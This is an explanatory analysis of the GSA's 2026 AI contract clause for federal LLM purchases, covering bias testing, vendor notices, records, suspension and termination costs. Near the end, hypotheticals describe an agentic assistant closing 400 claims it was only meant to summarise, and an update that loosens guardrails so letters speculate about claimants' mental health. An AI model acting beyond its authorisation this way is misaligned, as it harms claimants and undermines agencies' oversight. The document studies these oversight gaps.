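The order acknowledged some of this. It told OMB to account for technical limits, to let vendors take different approaches, and to let them satisfy the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a vendor gives its model). But the only dogma it named belongs mostly to the administration's opponents, which made it easy to suspect that officials would look for bias in only one direction.

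### OMB's guidance

OMB carried out the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, "Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles". Agencies had to make compliance with the principles a term of their LLM contracts, and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. GSA released the March draft five days before that deadline.

Under the guidance, agencies rely mainly on documents. For an ordinary purchase, an agency should obtain the vendor's acceptable-use policy, a model card (a summary of how the developer built and tested the model) or something similar, instructions for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that needs more can ask about system prompts, content filters, training steps that affect accuracy, and the results of bias tests. OMB discouraged agencies from demanding a model's parameters.

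Large developers already publish much of this, so a vendor can comply at little cost. Promising that a model will be neutral is much riskier, because the vendor cannot know what millions of future answers will contain.

### From two principles to "reasonable efforts"

GSA's March draft cited the executive order and named DEI as an ideological dogma that AI systems must not favour. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) warned that contractors might have to renegotiate their agreements with AI providers as a result. The draft also covered all AI systems, while the order's principles apply only to LLMs.

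The June draft covered only LLMs but set out both principles and banned the embedding of "partisan or ideological judgments", as Venable reported. Jenner & Block found that GSA had dropped the March draft's "commercial efforts" qualifier, which made the June draft stricter on this point. Without the qualifier, a vendor that had worked hard on neutrality could still be in breach because of what its model wrote.

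Companies objected that neutrality was not among the "matters within their control", as the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement put it in a comment that Will quoted. ACT asked GSA to ensure that the principles did not cover developers' good-faith decisions about training data. Every developer leaves out some text, such as spam or abusive forums, and a critic can call almost any such choice ideological. The principles were also among the main concerns of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the two groups that signed their joint letter, but these civil-liberties groups were worried about officials influencing what AI models tell people, whereas companies were worried about liability.

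In September GSA replaced the ban and the list of principles with a duty, which Will quotes. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts", in designing, training and configuring the LLM, to have it answer requests for facts or analysis and put "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first. The contractor must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information has gaps or contradictions.

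This requirement repeats the order's truth-seeking principle almost word for word, but it omits "historical" and sets a softer standard of effort. Of the order's two principles, GSA kept the one a contractor can do something about. The clause has no similar version of the neutrality principle, although "objectivity" partly covers it.

The new duty still fits some contractors badly. The reseller in the $4 million order for a document assistant neither designs nor trains a model. But it can choose a model with good test results and make sure the company building the assistant configures it sensibly, for example by instructing it to answer only from the uploaded case file, cite the page it used, and say when the file does not contain the answer. If a claimant's file has no date of birth, the assistant should say so rather than guess. The reseller can have this tested on a few hundred files before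 the agency starts work. For an agency that handles benefit claims, these steps are probably more useful than anything the clause could require about politics.

The sentence also has a drafting problem. It has a second "must" before "acknowledge uncertainty", so the "reasonable efforts" standard may not apply to that part. Read literally, that part even requires the contractor, not the LLM, to acknowledge uncertainty. GSA probably meant the standard to cover the whole sentence. But no LLM acknowledges uncertainty every time it should, so without that standard nearly every vendor would soon be in breach. Vendors therefore have good reason to ask the contracting officer which reading applies.

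### Documents on request and the right to test

The clause still uses the term "unbiased AI principles" in one requirement. Contractors must provide documentation and testing methods tied to the principles on request, Will reported. GSA cut its list of the principles, so a vendor that receives such a request has to look them up in the executive order.

The documents OMB described would probably satisfy most requests. Testing methods are more sensitive, because a developer may keep its test questions secret so nobody can train a model to answer them. According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft's documentation duties had an exception for trade secrets. Vendors should check whether their own contracts contain it.

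The government also keeps a right to test the LLM by automated means. It may check whether the answers are safe, truthful and free of bias, look for "unsolicited ideological content", and add any other factor it chooses. According to Zava, this right is in paragraph (j) and lets the government run its own benchmarks on the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for these tests.

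Testing the deployed system makes sense because a developer's published score usually covers the model alone. The document assistant adds a system prompt, a search index and perhaps a filter, each of which can change an answer. An agency that tested only the developer's model could miss a fault in the product its staff use.

The word "unsolicited" seems to come from the order's exception for judgments that a user prompts. If so, GSA dropped the duty of ideological neutrality but kept a test for it. An assistant that volunteers opinions about immigration while summarising a file may not breach the duty to answer factually if its facts are right. The government could still detect those opinions in testing and suspend the assistant, which the clause allows at any time. The undefined phrase therefore matters to vendors almost as much as a duty would.

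### How a bias test could work

Testers often use paired prompts, two requests that differ only in their political side. If the model treats them differently, the political side is probably the reason.

Suppose the agency tests the document assistant with 200 pairs of letters from claimants. The letters in each pair describe the same facts and make the same complaint, but one writer mentions volunteering for a Republican campaign and the other for a Democratic one. The assistant drafts a reply to each letter.

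A grader then compares the replies. The clause mentions automated assessments, so the grader would probably be a second LLM with written instructions. These might be to check whether both replies give the same facts, offer the same help and are equally polite, and whether either contains a political comment the claimant did not ask for. A careful tester shows the grader each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because LLM graders sometimes favour whichever reply comes first.

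If the grader finds that the assistant treated 186 of the 200 pairs evenly, the assistant scores 93%. It fails if the agency has set a threshold of 95%.

Before acting on that result, the agency should look at the 14 uneven pairs, because the score is 93% whichever side they favour. If seven favour each side, the assistant is inconsistent but has no partisan lean. If 13 favour the same side, chance is an unlikely explanation, since 14 coin tosses split at least that unevenly only about once in 550 attempts.

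The sample is also only 200 pairs, so chance alone can easily move the score by three points in either direction, and an assistant that failed might pass a retest with new letters. If the grader wrongly marks one balanced pair in 20 as uneven, a perfectly even-handed assistant will score 95% on average and fail about two tests in five.

Software can also write the prompts. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) describes Aymara AI, a safety-testing tool that generates tailored prompts after a developer describes its product and what it wants to test, such as compliance with a policy. An agency could use similar software to repeat a bias test cheaply after every update. The results would depend on the policy the agency supplied, so an official's one-page definition of "ideological content" would in effect determine the whole test.

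### What published tests have found

Anthropic (2025), in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A typical pair asked a model to argue that the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and then that the Republican approach is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers from six models, including its own. One score measured whether the model helped both sides equally well, and another how often it acknowledged opposing views. Four of the models scored as follows:

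| Model | Treated both sides evenly | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far ahead of Llama 4 on the first measure and slightly behind it on the second. An agency that used the second measure would have drawn a different conclusion from the same answers. Neither measure is clearly right. A persuasive essay that keeps mentioning the other side's case may be fair-minded, but it follows the user's request less well.

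Anthropic used its own model to grade its products against competitors', which is a reason for caution. It published the prompts and grading instructions and repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the individual judgments. Human graders agreed with each other less often, about 85% of the time. The models' agreement shows that they applied the instructions consistently, but both could miss something that many voters would notice.

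For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 LLMs and had 10,007 Americans assess the answers, producing 180,126 judgments. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Democrats saw this lean too, though Republicans saw more of it. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, followed by those of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok.

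Grok was thus among the most slanted models in one test and nearly the most even-handed in the other. This may be partly because Anthropic tested a later version, but the tests also measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for either party on request and still lean one way when asked a direct question. People also judge answers partly by their own views, so they may see a slant in an answer that states the evidence correctly.

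The same study gives the administration's complaint some support, because Americans of both parties saw a left-leaning slant in the models. People saw less slant after the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, and a vendor can add such an instruction to a system prompt in an afternoon. This is another reason to test the deployed product, and it suggests that even the minimum a reseller can do under the new duty sometimes works.

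Test results also depend on the tone of the prompts. OpenAI (2025), in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, tested its models with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded in five ways that ranged from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones, and charged liberal wording had the strongest effect. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than one answer in 10,000 showed any sign of political bias.

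That last figure is low partly because people seldom discuss politics with a chatbot. A benefits agency that sampled its own staff's requests would find hardly any bias, but it could find plenty if it gave the same assistant angry questions about abortion. The angry questions test for weaknesses, which are useful to know about. Unlike the sample, though, they don't show how the product behaves at work, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether staff can use it to summarise files.

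All these models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about the models agencies can buy in December 2026. The difficulties of measurement have not changed as the models have.

Graders can also misread why a model answered as it did. In July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* examined what LLMs say about supporting governments and protesting against them. The Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found statistically significant differences between answers about permissive governments and answers about restrictive ones. When models advised against protesting under restrictive governments, they often cited legal risk and personal safety rather than the governments' merits. A grader that recorded only the advice could mistake these warnings for support of the government.

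The model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence either, since the Oversight Board warned that plausible explanations can mislead users about what caused the differences. The Board also found that refusals take many forms, so a grader that counts only outright refusals could give a good score to a model that answers one side's question and changes the subject for the other.

### Choices left to the government

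As Will and Zava describe it, the clause leaves nearly all of these choices about testing to the government. Officials decide which topics to test, how to word the prompts, which grader to use and how to instruct it. They also decide what score is good enough and how often to repeat the test. The clause requires the assessment to be automated, but that rules out very little. Its reference to other factors leaves even the list of subjects open.

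The hardest choice is how to test questions where the evidence favours one side. Suppose a tester asks a model to explain why vaccines cause autism, and then to explain why they do not. A truthful model will treat the two requests differently, because large studies have found no such link. A grader that rewards equal treatment would mark the model down for following the duty to prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry. The tester can avoid this by leaving out questions with a known answer, but somebody then has to decide which questions have one.

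The decision can also change over time. Two months after the executive order, Maietta (2025) asked in a conference talk, *Addressing Emergent Regulations on Unbiased AI*, what happens when the standard changes because of new guidance or a shift in the public mood. A vendor could pass a test in 2026 and fail it in 2029 with the same model and the same answers, because a different administration had rewritten the grader's instructions.

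### The reactions in October

Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the language on the principles. She told Will that GSA could do only so much while the executive order stands, but that the changes reflect "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

The tests support her technical objection, since researchers using reasonable methods can disagree about which products are biased. Her contractual objection follows from the supply chain, because a reseller that guaranteed neutrality would be guaranteeing another company's training decisions and adding to its own exposure under the False Claims Act. Her point about the executive order still matters to vendors, because the order and OMB's guidance bind the agencies that buy through GSA. An agency that finds the clause too weak may add the full principles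 to the orders it places.

Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supported evaluating AI for bias, which she called a significant problem in various models. But she objected that GSA had put this in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content". She said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and that it could mean "very different things to different people". She worried it might be code for the government deciding that certain content is ideological and refusing to work with companies whose models produce it. She wanted requirements that contractors and reasonably educated members of the public can understand. She said the government was moving in the right direction, but that some of the language was still "somewhat alarming".

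Her distinction is useful. An agency can define bias in the document assistant as treating some claimants worse than others, and then measure it. It has no comparable reference point for "ideological content". If the assistant writes that a claimant's disability makes it harder to find work, one official may call that a fact from the file and another may call it a political view about disadvantage.

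Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT was more positive. He expected the "really scaled-back version" to have significantly fewer harmful effects and thought it offered less opportunity for "political weaponization" than GSA's earlier texts. His remaining concern was the duty that replaced the principles. He said an administration that wanted to advance a political agenda with its AI vendors could interpret accuracy and objectivity broadly, and an official could use that latitude to pressure a company.

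Vendors have some protection against this because courts can apply the "reasonable efforts" standard. A vendor with dated records of its tests could defend itself against a claim that it had ignored accuracy. The protection is weaker in practice because an official can influence a company without winning a lawsuit. A phone call about a disappointing test score may be enough if the company hopes to renew a large contract.

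### The case for testing

The government has a strong case for running its own tests. Private companies test products before relying on them, and a vendor that designs its own bias test has an incentive to choose one it passes. Zava likewise advises private buyers to keep control of both the test cases and the method of judging the results. The need is greater in government because a customer who dislikes a shop's chatbot can go elsewhere, but a claimant has only one benefits agency, which owes people the same service whatever their politics. Testing can also catch a small bias spread over thousands of files.

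The executive order says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI models work in the private market, but should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Vendors can still sell other products to other customers.

The government differs from an ordinary buyer when it tests a model's answers about the government. An agency has no political interest in how a truck performs in a test, but the officials who define "ideological" work for people with a stake in how a model answers questions about immigration enforcement or the last election. Pressure from these officials could also change the model that the public uses.

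In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups that took its money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the programme. A developer could try a similar argument if an agency demanded changes to a model that the developer also sells to the public. The argument would be weaker against the September wording than against the June draft, because a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy does not require anyone to adopt a view.

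GSA could address much of McSherry's objection without giving up the right to test. It could publish a definition of "unsolicited ideological content", the grader's instructions and a sample of the prompts, and keep the rest secret so that developers cannot train for them. It could also report which way the uneven answers leaned, and let the vendor see and dispute those answers before anyone acts on the score. Outsiders could then swap the party names and rerun the test to check whether it treats both parties alike.

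Until GSA publishes something like this, a vendor can best defend itself by testing the product it delivers and repeating the test after each change of model. If an agency then reports that the document assistant favours one party's supporters, the reseller can compare the agency's prompts with its own, or at least show that its test on 200 pairs of claimants' letters gave a different result.

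## Notices, records, suspension and termination

A bias test measures an LLM only as it was on the day of the test. Developers keep changing their models after a sale, and hosts change the filters around them, so an agency that approved the document assistant in January may be using a noticeably different product by June. The clause requires vendors to report some of these changes, report their own violations, and keep records that the agency can request. It also lets the agency stop using the LLM, and it limits the removal costs a vendor can owe after the agency ends an order for cause.

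### What a vendor must report

A vendor that materially violates the clause has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. In effect, the vendor must report itself or its suppliers, for example if the hosting company has used case files to train a model.

Wiley's summary gives the deadline as "within 72 hours of a material violation". Read literally, this means the 72 hours start at the violation, so a reseller that learned of the host's training two weeks afterwards would already have missed the deadline. The only workable reading is that the 72 hours start when the reseller discovers the violation. Venable reported that GSA's June draft counted from discovery for its 72-hour deadline on security incidents. The hours include weekends, so a reseller that finds a violation at 4 p.m. on a Friday has until 4 p.m. on Monday.

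The second notice concerns changes to the LLM. The contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government of a "material change that materially increases" bias in the outputs, decreases safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness, Will reported. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, according to Zava. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and the negative effects it found. A reseller may struggle to state the purpose, because developers do not always explain why they changed a model.

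Two further duties apply when a model is about to disappear.

| Event | What the vendor must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Material violation of the clause | Notify the contracting officer | Within 72 hours, presumably from discovery |
| Material change for the worse | Notify the government, with an evaluation | Within seven calendar days of identifying it |
| Vendor discontinues or replaces a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side | For at least 30 calendar days for a major version, 15 for a minor one |
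| Another company retires the model | Pass on the notice and make best efforts to provide the successor | Notice within five business days of receiving it; successor as soon as it is available |

The ordering agency's contracting officer needs the notice first because that agency's staff are using the product, but a careful reseller would also send a copy to GSA's contracting officer.

### Incident reports in the drafts

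GSA's March draft relied much more on reports of security incidents. The draft required contractors to file forms within 72 hours with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps federal agencies defend their computer systems, and then to send daily status updates, according to Venable. They also had to preserve logs and other evidence for 90 days, Subject to Inquiry reported. The reporting deadlines ranged from one to 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. The June draft kept the 72-hour deadline and the daily updates.

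CISA can use an incident report to warn other agencies about an attacker, while a contracting officer uses a violation notice to decide whether a vendor has kept its promises. If a skilled attacker breaks into a host that did everything the clause requires, that is an incident but perhaps not a violation. A host violates the clause if its own staff train a model on case files, even though no attack has occurred.

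Neither Will nor Zava mentions a requirement in the issued text to report to CISA, and Wiley's list of the contractor's main duties includes only the violation notice. A vendor may still have to report a security breach, because security rules for government cloud services and other clauses in the same contract commonly require incident reports.

GSA also moved from advance warning to later notice. In March it wanted 30 days' written notice before a contractor added or materially changed a service provider, according to Holland & Knight. In June it asked for 30 days' notice of planned material changes to the LLM. With 30 days, an agency can test the new version before its staff use it. But a reseller can give that notice only if the developer has warned it, and many developers announce an update on the day they release it. Resellers can meet the deadline in the issued clause, but an agency's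 staff may have been using the altered model for weeks before the agency hears of the change.

The side-by-side testing period partly makes up for this loss, but vendors and agencies may disagree about when it applies. If a developer installs a new version under the old name, the agency would call it a replacement and ask for its 15 or 30 days of testing, while the vendor would call it an update and send a notice afterwards.

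### Records

The clause requires two kinds of record from the product itself, in addition to flowdowns, attestations, due-diligence notes and the bias documentation that agencies can request.

Zava reports that, for agentic systems, paragraph (f) requires a summary of the intermediate actions recorded on the way to an answer, the model that handled the request, the sources it retrieved, and whether a human reviewer had access. The agency must be able to obtain this summary through a documented API, along with an audit trail for administrators. This requirement covers only functions the system performs and records. If a required capability does not exist when the agency awards the contract, the vendor may develop it on a best-efforts basis and provide an interim method.

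GSA states in the clause that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The caution is sensible because a log can show that the document assistant opened a claimant's medical letter before drafting a refusal, but not how much weight the model gave the letter.

The second record comes at the end of the contract. The vendor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, unless the government directs otherwise in writing, and must document the deletion. The clause lists "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", as well as backups and derivatives. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and let software search it.) A certificate that mentions only the uploaded files would therefore be incomplete. Before the contract closes, an agency that wants to keep using a fine-tuned model it paid for should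 ask for a copy or give a written instruction to preserve it.

#### Trade secrets

Will's account of the issued terms does not mention the trade-secret exception that Crowell & Moring found in the June draft.

Other laws protect a vendor's secrets after the agency has a document containing them. Federal employees can face prosecution for disclosing a company's trade secrets without authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information from the public. The June exception would have let the vendor withhold the document from the agency itself, which matters more to a developer with secret test questions.

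When the contractor is a reseller, the confidential information usually belongs to someone else. A developer that will not show its test methods to the reseller may agree to show them directly to the agency, marked as confidential. The parties should arrange this before the agency asks for the documents, because a reseller that has promised documents it cannot obtain is in a weak position.

### Suspension at any time

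The agency's quickest remedy is to suspend use of the LLM, which the clause allows "at any time". Will contrasts this with the June draft, under which a suspension could last "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The March draft similarly allowed suspension until the vendor had resolved the issues to the government's satisfaction, according to Fox Rothschild.

Under the drafts, a suspension was tied to a performance issue, so a vendor could ask what the issue was, fix it and ask for the product to be reinstated. The issued text requires neither a problem nor a finding for a suspension, and it sets no limit on how long one may last.

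An agency needs an emergency stop. If the assistant starts putting one claimant's details into another's letter, officials should turn it off without waiting to find out why. But an official could also suspend a product because someone disliked its answer about immigration, and the vendor would have no stated fault to correct. A suspension that lasts until the order expires would have much the same result as a termination, without the procedure a termination requires.

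The financial effect of a suspension depends largely on who pays while the assistant is off. If the $4 million order runs for four years at a flat rate, each month is worth about $83,000. A reseller with a flat subscription can argue that the agency owes the fee whether or not staff log in. A reseller that charges for each document earns nothing during the suspension, though it may still owe the host a monthly minimum. The parties can settle this with one sentence in the order, and the reseller has a strong reason to ask for it.

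### Notice, cure and termination for cause

The government can terminate a commercial contract for cause when the contractor has broken it. It can also end most contracts for its own convenience, but it then pays for the work done and certain costs of stopping. Termination for cause is worse for the contractor because the government may claim damages, and other agencies see the termination when they consider the contractor for later work.

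According to Crowell & Moring, the June draft required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the breach, or "cure" it, before terminating for cause. ACT asked GSA in August for a defined cure period. Will reports the new cap on decommissioning costs but does not say whether the clause still includes notice and cure.

A vendor will probably get notice and time to cure anyway. The July 2025 executive order on bias directed agencies to charge vendors for decommissioning when a contract is terminated after a reasonable period to cure. Under the FAR's rules for commercial purchases, contracting officers have also long had to send a cure notice before terminating for any reason other than late delivery. A cure period with a set number of days in the vendor's own contract would be more useful to it than either of these.

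The number of days allowed for a cure matters because some AI faults take much longer to fix than others. The FAR's standard cure notice gives a contractor ten days, or longer if the official allows it. A host can restore a filter in an afternoon, but a developer may need months to retrain a model and would be unlikely to do so for one reseller. In practice, a reseller can cure a fault in the model only by returning to an earlier version, adding a check around the model, or moving to another developer. Ten days is enough to return to an earlier version if the host has kept it.

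### The cap on decommissioning costs

After a termination for cause, agency staff still have to retrieve their files, disconnect the assistant from the case-management system and find another way to draft letters. Fox Rothschild warned that the March draft made vendors liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" if they lost a contract for failing to comply with the unbiased AI principles. Crowell & Moring reported that the June draft capped this liability. The issued text sets the cap at 25% of the affected task or delivery order, which is $1 million for the document assistant.

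If the cap is $1 million, an agency that spends $300,000 on removal can charge the company $300,000, but an agency that spends $1.6 million must cover $600,000 itself. Tying the cap to the order also protects a company with a large Schedule business, because a failure on one small order does not put a quarter of all its federal sales at risk.

The parties may disagree about what counts as the value of the order, because agencies often buy one year and take options on more. If the $4 million covers four years and the agency has bought only the first two, the reseller will say the order is worth $2 million and the cap is $500,000. The parties can avoid this dispute by writing the dollar figure into the order.

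The cap limits only decommissioning costs. The agency might separately claim the extra price of a replacement product as ordinary damages. Baker Botts also warned in March of exposure under the False Claims Act, which has its own penalties. After a costly failure, the vendor will therefore want every expense classified as decommissioning so that the cap applies, while the agency will want as few as possible classified that way.

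Even the capped amount could ruin a reseller. If it keeps 5% of the $4 million, it earns $200,000 over the life of the order and risks five times that. Commercial AI terms commonly limit what a developer owes its customers, often to the past year's fees, so the reseller may not be able to recover the money from the developer whose model caused the problem.

### An update that loosens the guardrails

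Suppose the developer releases a new version of its model on Monday 1 March 2027, and the host installs it that night. The old version refused to guess from the tone of a letter whether a claimant was mentally ill. After complaints about needless refusals, the developer trained the new version to refuse less often.

The reseller tests the assistant every week on 50 invented case files. The old version declined to guess in 49 of them. On Thursday 4 March an engineer sees that the new version declined in only 30, runs the test again and gets nearly the same result. The reseller has now identified a change that decreases a behavioural constraint, and a fall from 49 to 30 is too large to call immaterial. The reseller must therefore notify the agency by Thursday 11 March.

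The deadline could arguably be earlier. If the developer promised "fewer unnecessary refusals" in its release notes on 1 March, the agency could say that the reseller identified the change when it read them, so the notice would be due on 8 March. A cautious reseller would therefore count from the first warning it receives.

The agency may also find out first, through a caseworker or its own automated tests. The reseller should still send the notice, because the agency needs the evaluation and the list of negative effects. The developer probably knew before anyone else, but it doesn't have to notify the agency directly.

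The clause requires the reseller to report a change like the loosened guardrail but does not clearly forbid it, so the change is not necessarily a violation. The 72-hour notice therefore does not apply at first. It could apply if the reseller misses the seven-day deadline, because missing it would be a breach. If that breach is material, the reseller must report it by the end of Sunday 14 March.

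If all goes well, the reseller sends its notice on Friday 5 March and the agency suspends the assistant the same day. The host restores the old version the following week, the reseller repeats its test, and staff return to work. The reseller owes no decommissioning costs. The agency could still end the order if it had lost confidence in the product, but without a breach it would have to terminate for convenience, and the 25% provision concerns termination for cause.

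The reseller faces far more risk if it runs no tests and ignores a warning from the host. By May the agency has sent letters that speculate about claimants' mental health, and it learns of the problem from an angry family. The agency gives the reseller written notice, the reseller does nothing during the cure period, and the agency terminates for cause. The reseller then owes the reasonable cost of removal, up to $1 million, and possibly damages.

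### Where the notices could fail

Vendors must judge materiality twice when deciding whether to send a change notice about bias, because both the change and the resulting increase in bias must be material. As Will quotes the sentence, the second test may not cover the other effects, so a material change that slightly weakens a guardrail could be reportable even though one that slightly increases bias is not. GSA added a definition of "Material Change" in June, as Wiley noted in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, but ACT objected to the language as absolute and asked for a risk-based test.

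ACT had a point, because the same change can be harmless in one office and serious in another. If a model becomes slightly worse at arithmetic, this hardly affects an agency that uses it to draft invitations, but it could affect every letter from an agency that uses it to calculate benefits. An order can solve this better than a government-wide clause. The agency and the reseller could agree on a set of test files and treat a drop in the model's score of more than, for example, five percentage points as material.

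They would also need to agree on which version to use as the baseline. Suppose a host makes ten small updates in a year, and each lowers the refusal rate in the reseller's test by one percentage point. No single update looks material, but by the end of the year the refusal rate is ten points lower than that of the product the agency approved. Comparing each version with the one the agency first accepted, rather than only with the previous version, would catch this.

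A change that strengthens a model's guardrails can also require notice. For example, a developer may tighten the model's rules about violence, after which an agency's assistant refuses to summarise assault cases. The reseller probably has to give notice because the assistant now performs worse for that agency.

The seven-day deadline runs from when the contractor identifies a change, which also gives a reseller some reason not to look for one. The duty to use best efforts in overseeing subcontractors counters this incentive, since a reseller that never tests its product would struggle to show that it met the duty. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements for Government Contractors* (2026) advised contractors in July to secure advance notice of model changes from their LLM providers. That remains good advice, though a small reseller may get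 only the announcements the developer sends to its mailing list.

The largest gap concerns AI agents that do something nobody authorised. Suppose the document assistant can also operate the case-management system, and it closes 400 open claims it was only supposed to summarise. The agency has used the same model for months, so there is no change to report. The assistant sent no data to outsiders and the vendor trained nothing on the files, so it is hard to say which part of the clause the vendor violated. On this reading, the closed claims would not by themselves trigger either notice.

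The answer would differ if the assistant had emailed the 400 files to an outside address. The clause restricts who may access government data, and a disclosure on that scale would very likely be a material violation. The reseller would also owe a change notice if it traced the behaviour to a recent update. In both cases, the agent's disobedience alone would not create the duty.

The March draft might have covered the closed claims, because GovWin described the draft's 72-hour duty as applying to "AI-related incidents". Under the issued text, the agency's best source may be the summary of intermediate actions, which should show the assistant closing each claim if the system recorded it. But an official has to ask for that summary, and may not think to until claimants start calling. An agency that lets an LLM act on its records should add to the order a requirement that the vendor report any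 unauthorised action within a set number of hours of discovering it.

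## How the clause enters contracts and whether vendors will accept it

The reseller owes these notices only if its contract contains the clause. For the $4 million document assistant, that depends mostly on when GSA issued the solicitation. The clause became mandatory for solicitations issued from Monday 19 October 2026. Contracting officers may choose whether to add it to older ones, so a solicitation that GSA issued on Friday 16 October could lead to a contract next spring without the clause.

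GSA can change the terms of existing Schedule contracts only if the companies holding them agree, and it plans to collect that agreement through Refresh 34.

### Refresh 34 and the cost of refusing it

GSA previewed Refresh 34 on 5 October, days after it released a delayed Refresh 33, according to the law firm Covington's blog, *Inside Government Contracts*. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reported that GSA had scheduled a webinar for contractors on 26 October and the refresh for 6 November. It is unclear whether GSA kept to that date. It had already moved the AI clause from Refresh 31 to Refresh 32, then left it out of Refresh 32 as well. GSA's *Attachment for SF30* (2026) shows that the only clause added in Refresh 32 was about discrimination in diversity programmes. A contractor should therefore check whether GSA has sent it a modification.

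The time to accept is also uncertain, because GSA sets it separately for each refresh. It allowed 30 days for Refresh 32. Hagan (2026), in *A Guide to MAS Solicitation Refresh #33*, told contractors to expect 90 days for the next one. If GSA did issue Refresh 34 on 6 November, the recent periods would produce these deadlines:

| Earlier refresh | Time to accept | Same period counted from 6 November 2026 |
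|---|---|---|
| Refresh 31, as planned in March 2026 | 60 days | 5 January 2027 |
| Refresh 32, June 2026 | 30 days | 6 December 2026 |
| Refresh 33, autumn 2026 | 90 days | 4 February 2027 |

A company that refuses can lose its whole Schedule business. When GSA (2023) sent out Refresh 19, it warned that contractors who missed the deadline might lose access to its eTools, have their contracts cancelled, or both. The eTools include the online catalogue where agencies find products and the system where they ask for quotes, so a contractor who keeps its contract but loses access has little chance of winning orders. Venable noted in March that contracting officers can grant exceptions to a mass modification but often refuse.

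A company usually can't accept the rest of a refresh and reject the AI clause. For example, a reseller that sells $30 million of laptops and $200,000 of chatbot subscriptions a year through the Schedule would accept the modification to protect its laptop sales. If it dislikes the clause, it can take the chatbot off its price list, and the clause will have no effect on it once it stops selling LLMs. Almost every contractor could therefore accept Refresh 34 while some stopped selling AI to the government, and GSA would not see those withdrawals in the acceptance figures.

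In April, when GSA was planning a 60-day deadline, the law firm Bradley (2026) argued that this gave contractors too little time to prepare. Some contractors have a little more time than that, because most of the clause's duties begin only when an agency buys an LLM. A contractor can accept the clause early and use the following months to get its suppliers' agreement, provided that it takes no LLM orders in the meantime. But a company that already sells a chatbot to six departments has to persuade its developer and host to agree before the next order arrives, and a 30-day deadline would make that very hard.

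#### Orders already under way

Suppose the agency placed a four-year order for the document assistant in early September 2026, before GSA issued the clause. Accepting Refresh 34 changes the reseller's Schedule contract but may not change that order.

In June, GSA's Refresh 32 applied the diversity clause to existing orders as well as future ones, because the agency was carrying out an executive order. The refresh's other changes applied only to new orders, and existing orders kept their original terms. If GSA treats the AI clause like those other changes, the ordering agency's case files could go through the assistant without the clause's protection until September 2030.

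The agency's contracting officer could still add the clause to the order, but would have to offer something in return, such as a longer term or a higher price. The best time is probably when the agency is already negotiating with the reseller for something else, such as more users or a new feature. An agency with sensitive files should not wait four years for the order to expire.

### What a formal rule would add

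Will reported that GSA has promised a rulemaking but set no date for it, and that until then companies can send feedback through the agency's website for the regulation's overhaul. GSA is under little pressure to hurry because the deviation does not expire.

Critics of deviations mainly object that contractors have to sign the terms before the public process has finished. GSA replies that it took two rounds of comments, and the record largely supports this, since GSA changed the flowdown rule and most of the language on bias in ways commenters had asked for. A spokesperson told Will that GSA was using the feedback to "clarify definitions and contractor obligations, and improve commercial workability".

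Under 41 U.S.C. 1707, a procurement rule that imposes significant costs on contractors generally cannot take effect until 60 days after the agency publishes it for comment. GSA published the June draft 124 days before the clause became mandatory, so it can argue that it met the statute's purpose and perhaps its literal requirements.

A critic would answer that GSA did not publish this version of the text for comment. For ordinary regulations, courts ask whether the final version is a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that readers of the proposal could have seen the change coming. GSA's narrower flowdown rule passes that test easily, because commenters had argued for it. The right to suspend an LLM "at any time" is harder to defend. The June draft tied the length of a suspension to performance problems, so a vendor that found that wording tolerable had no reason to comment on a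 broader power.

A formal rule would also make GSA explain its decisions. In the notice for Refresh 31, GSA (2026) said it would consider comments on the March draft but "will not issue a formal response". When an agency issues a final rule, it normally publishes answers to the main objections. Palantir can see from the September text that the prime contractor is still responsible for the clause, but not why GSA rejected its arguments. GSA would also normally have to analyse the effect on small businesses, which would test the claim that they bear the heaviest costs.

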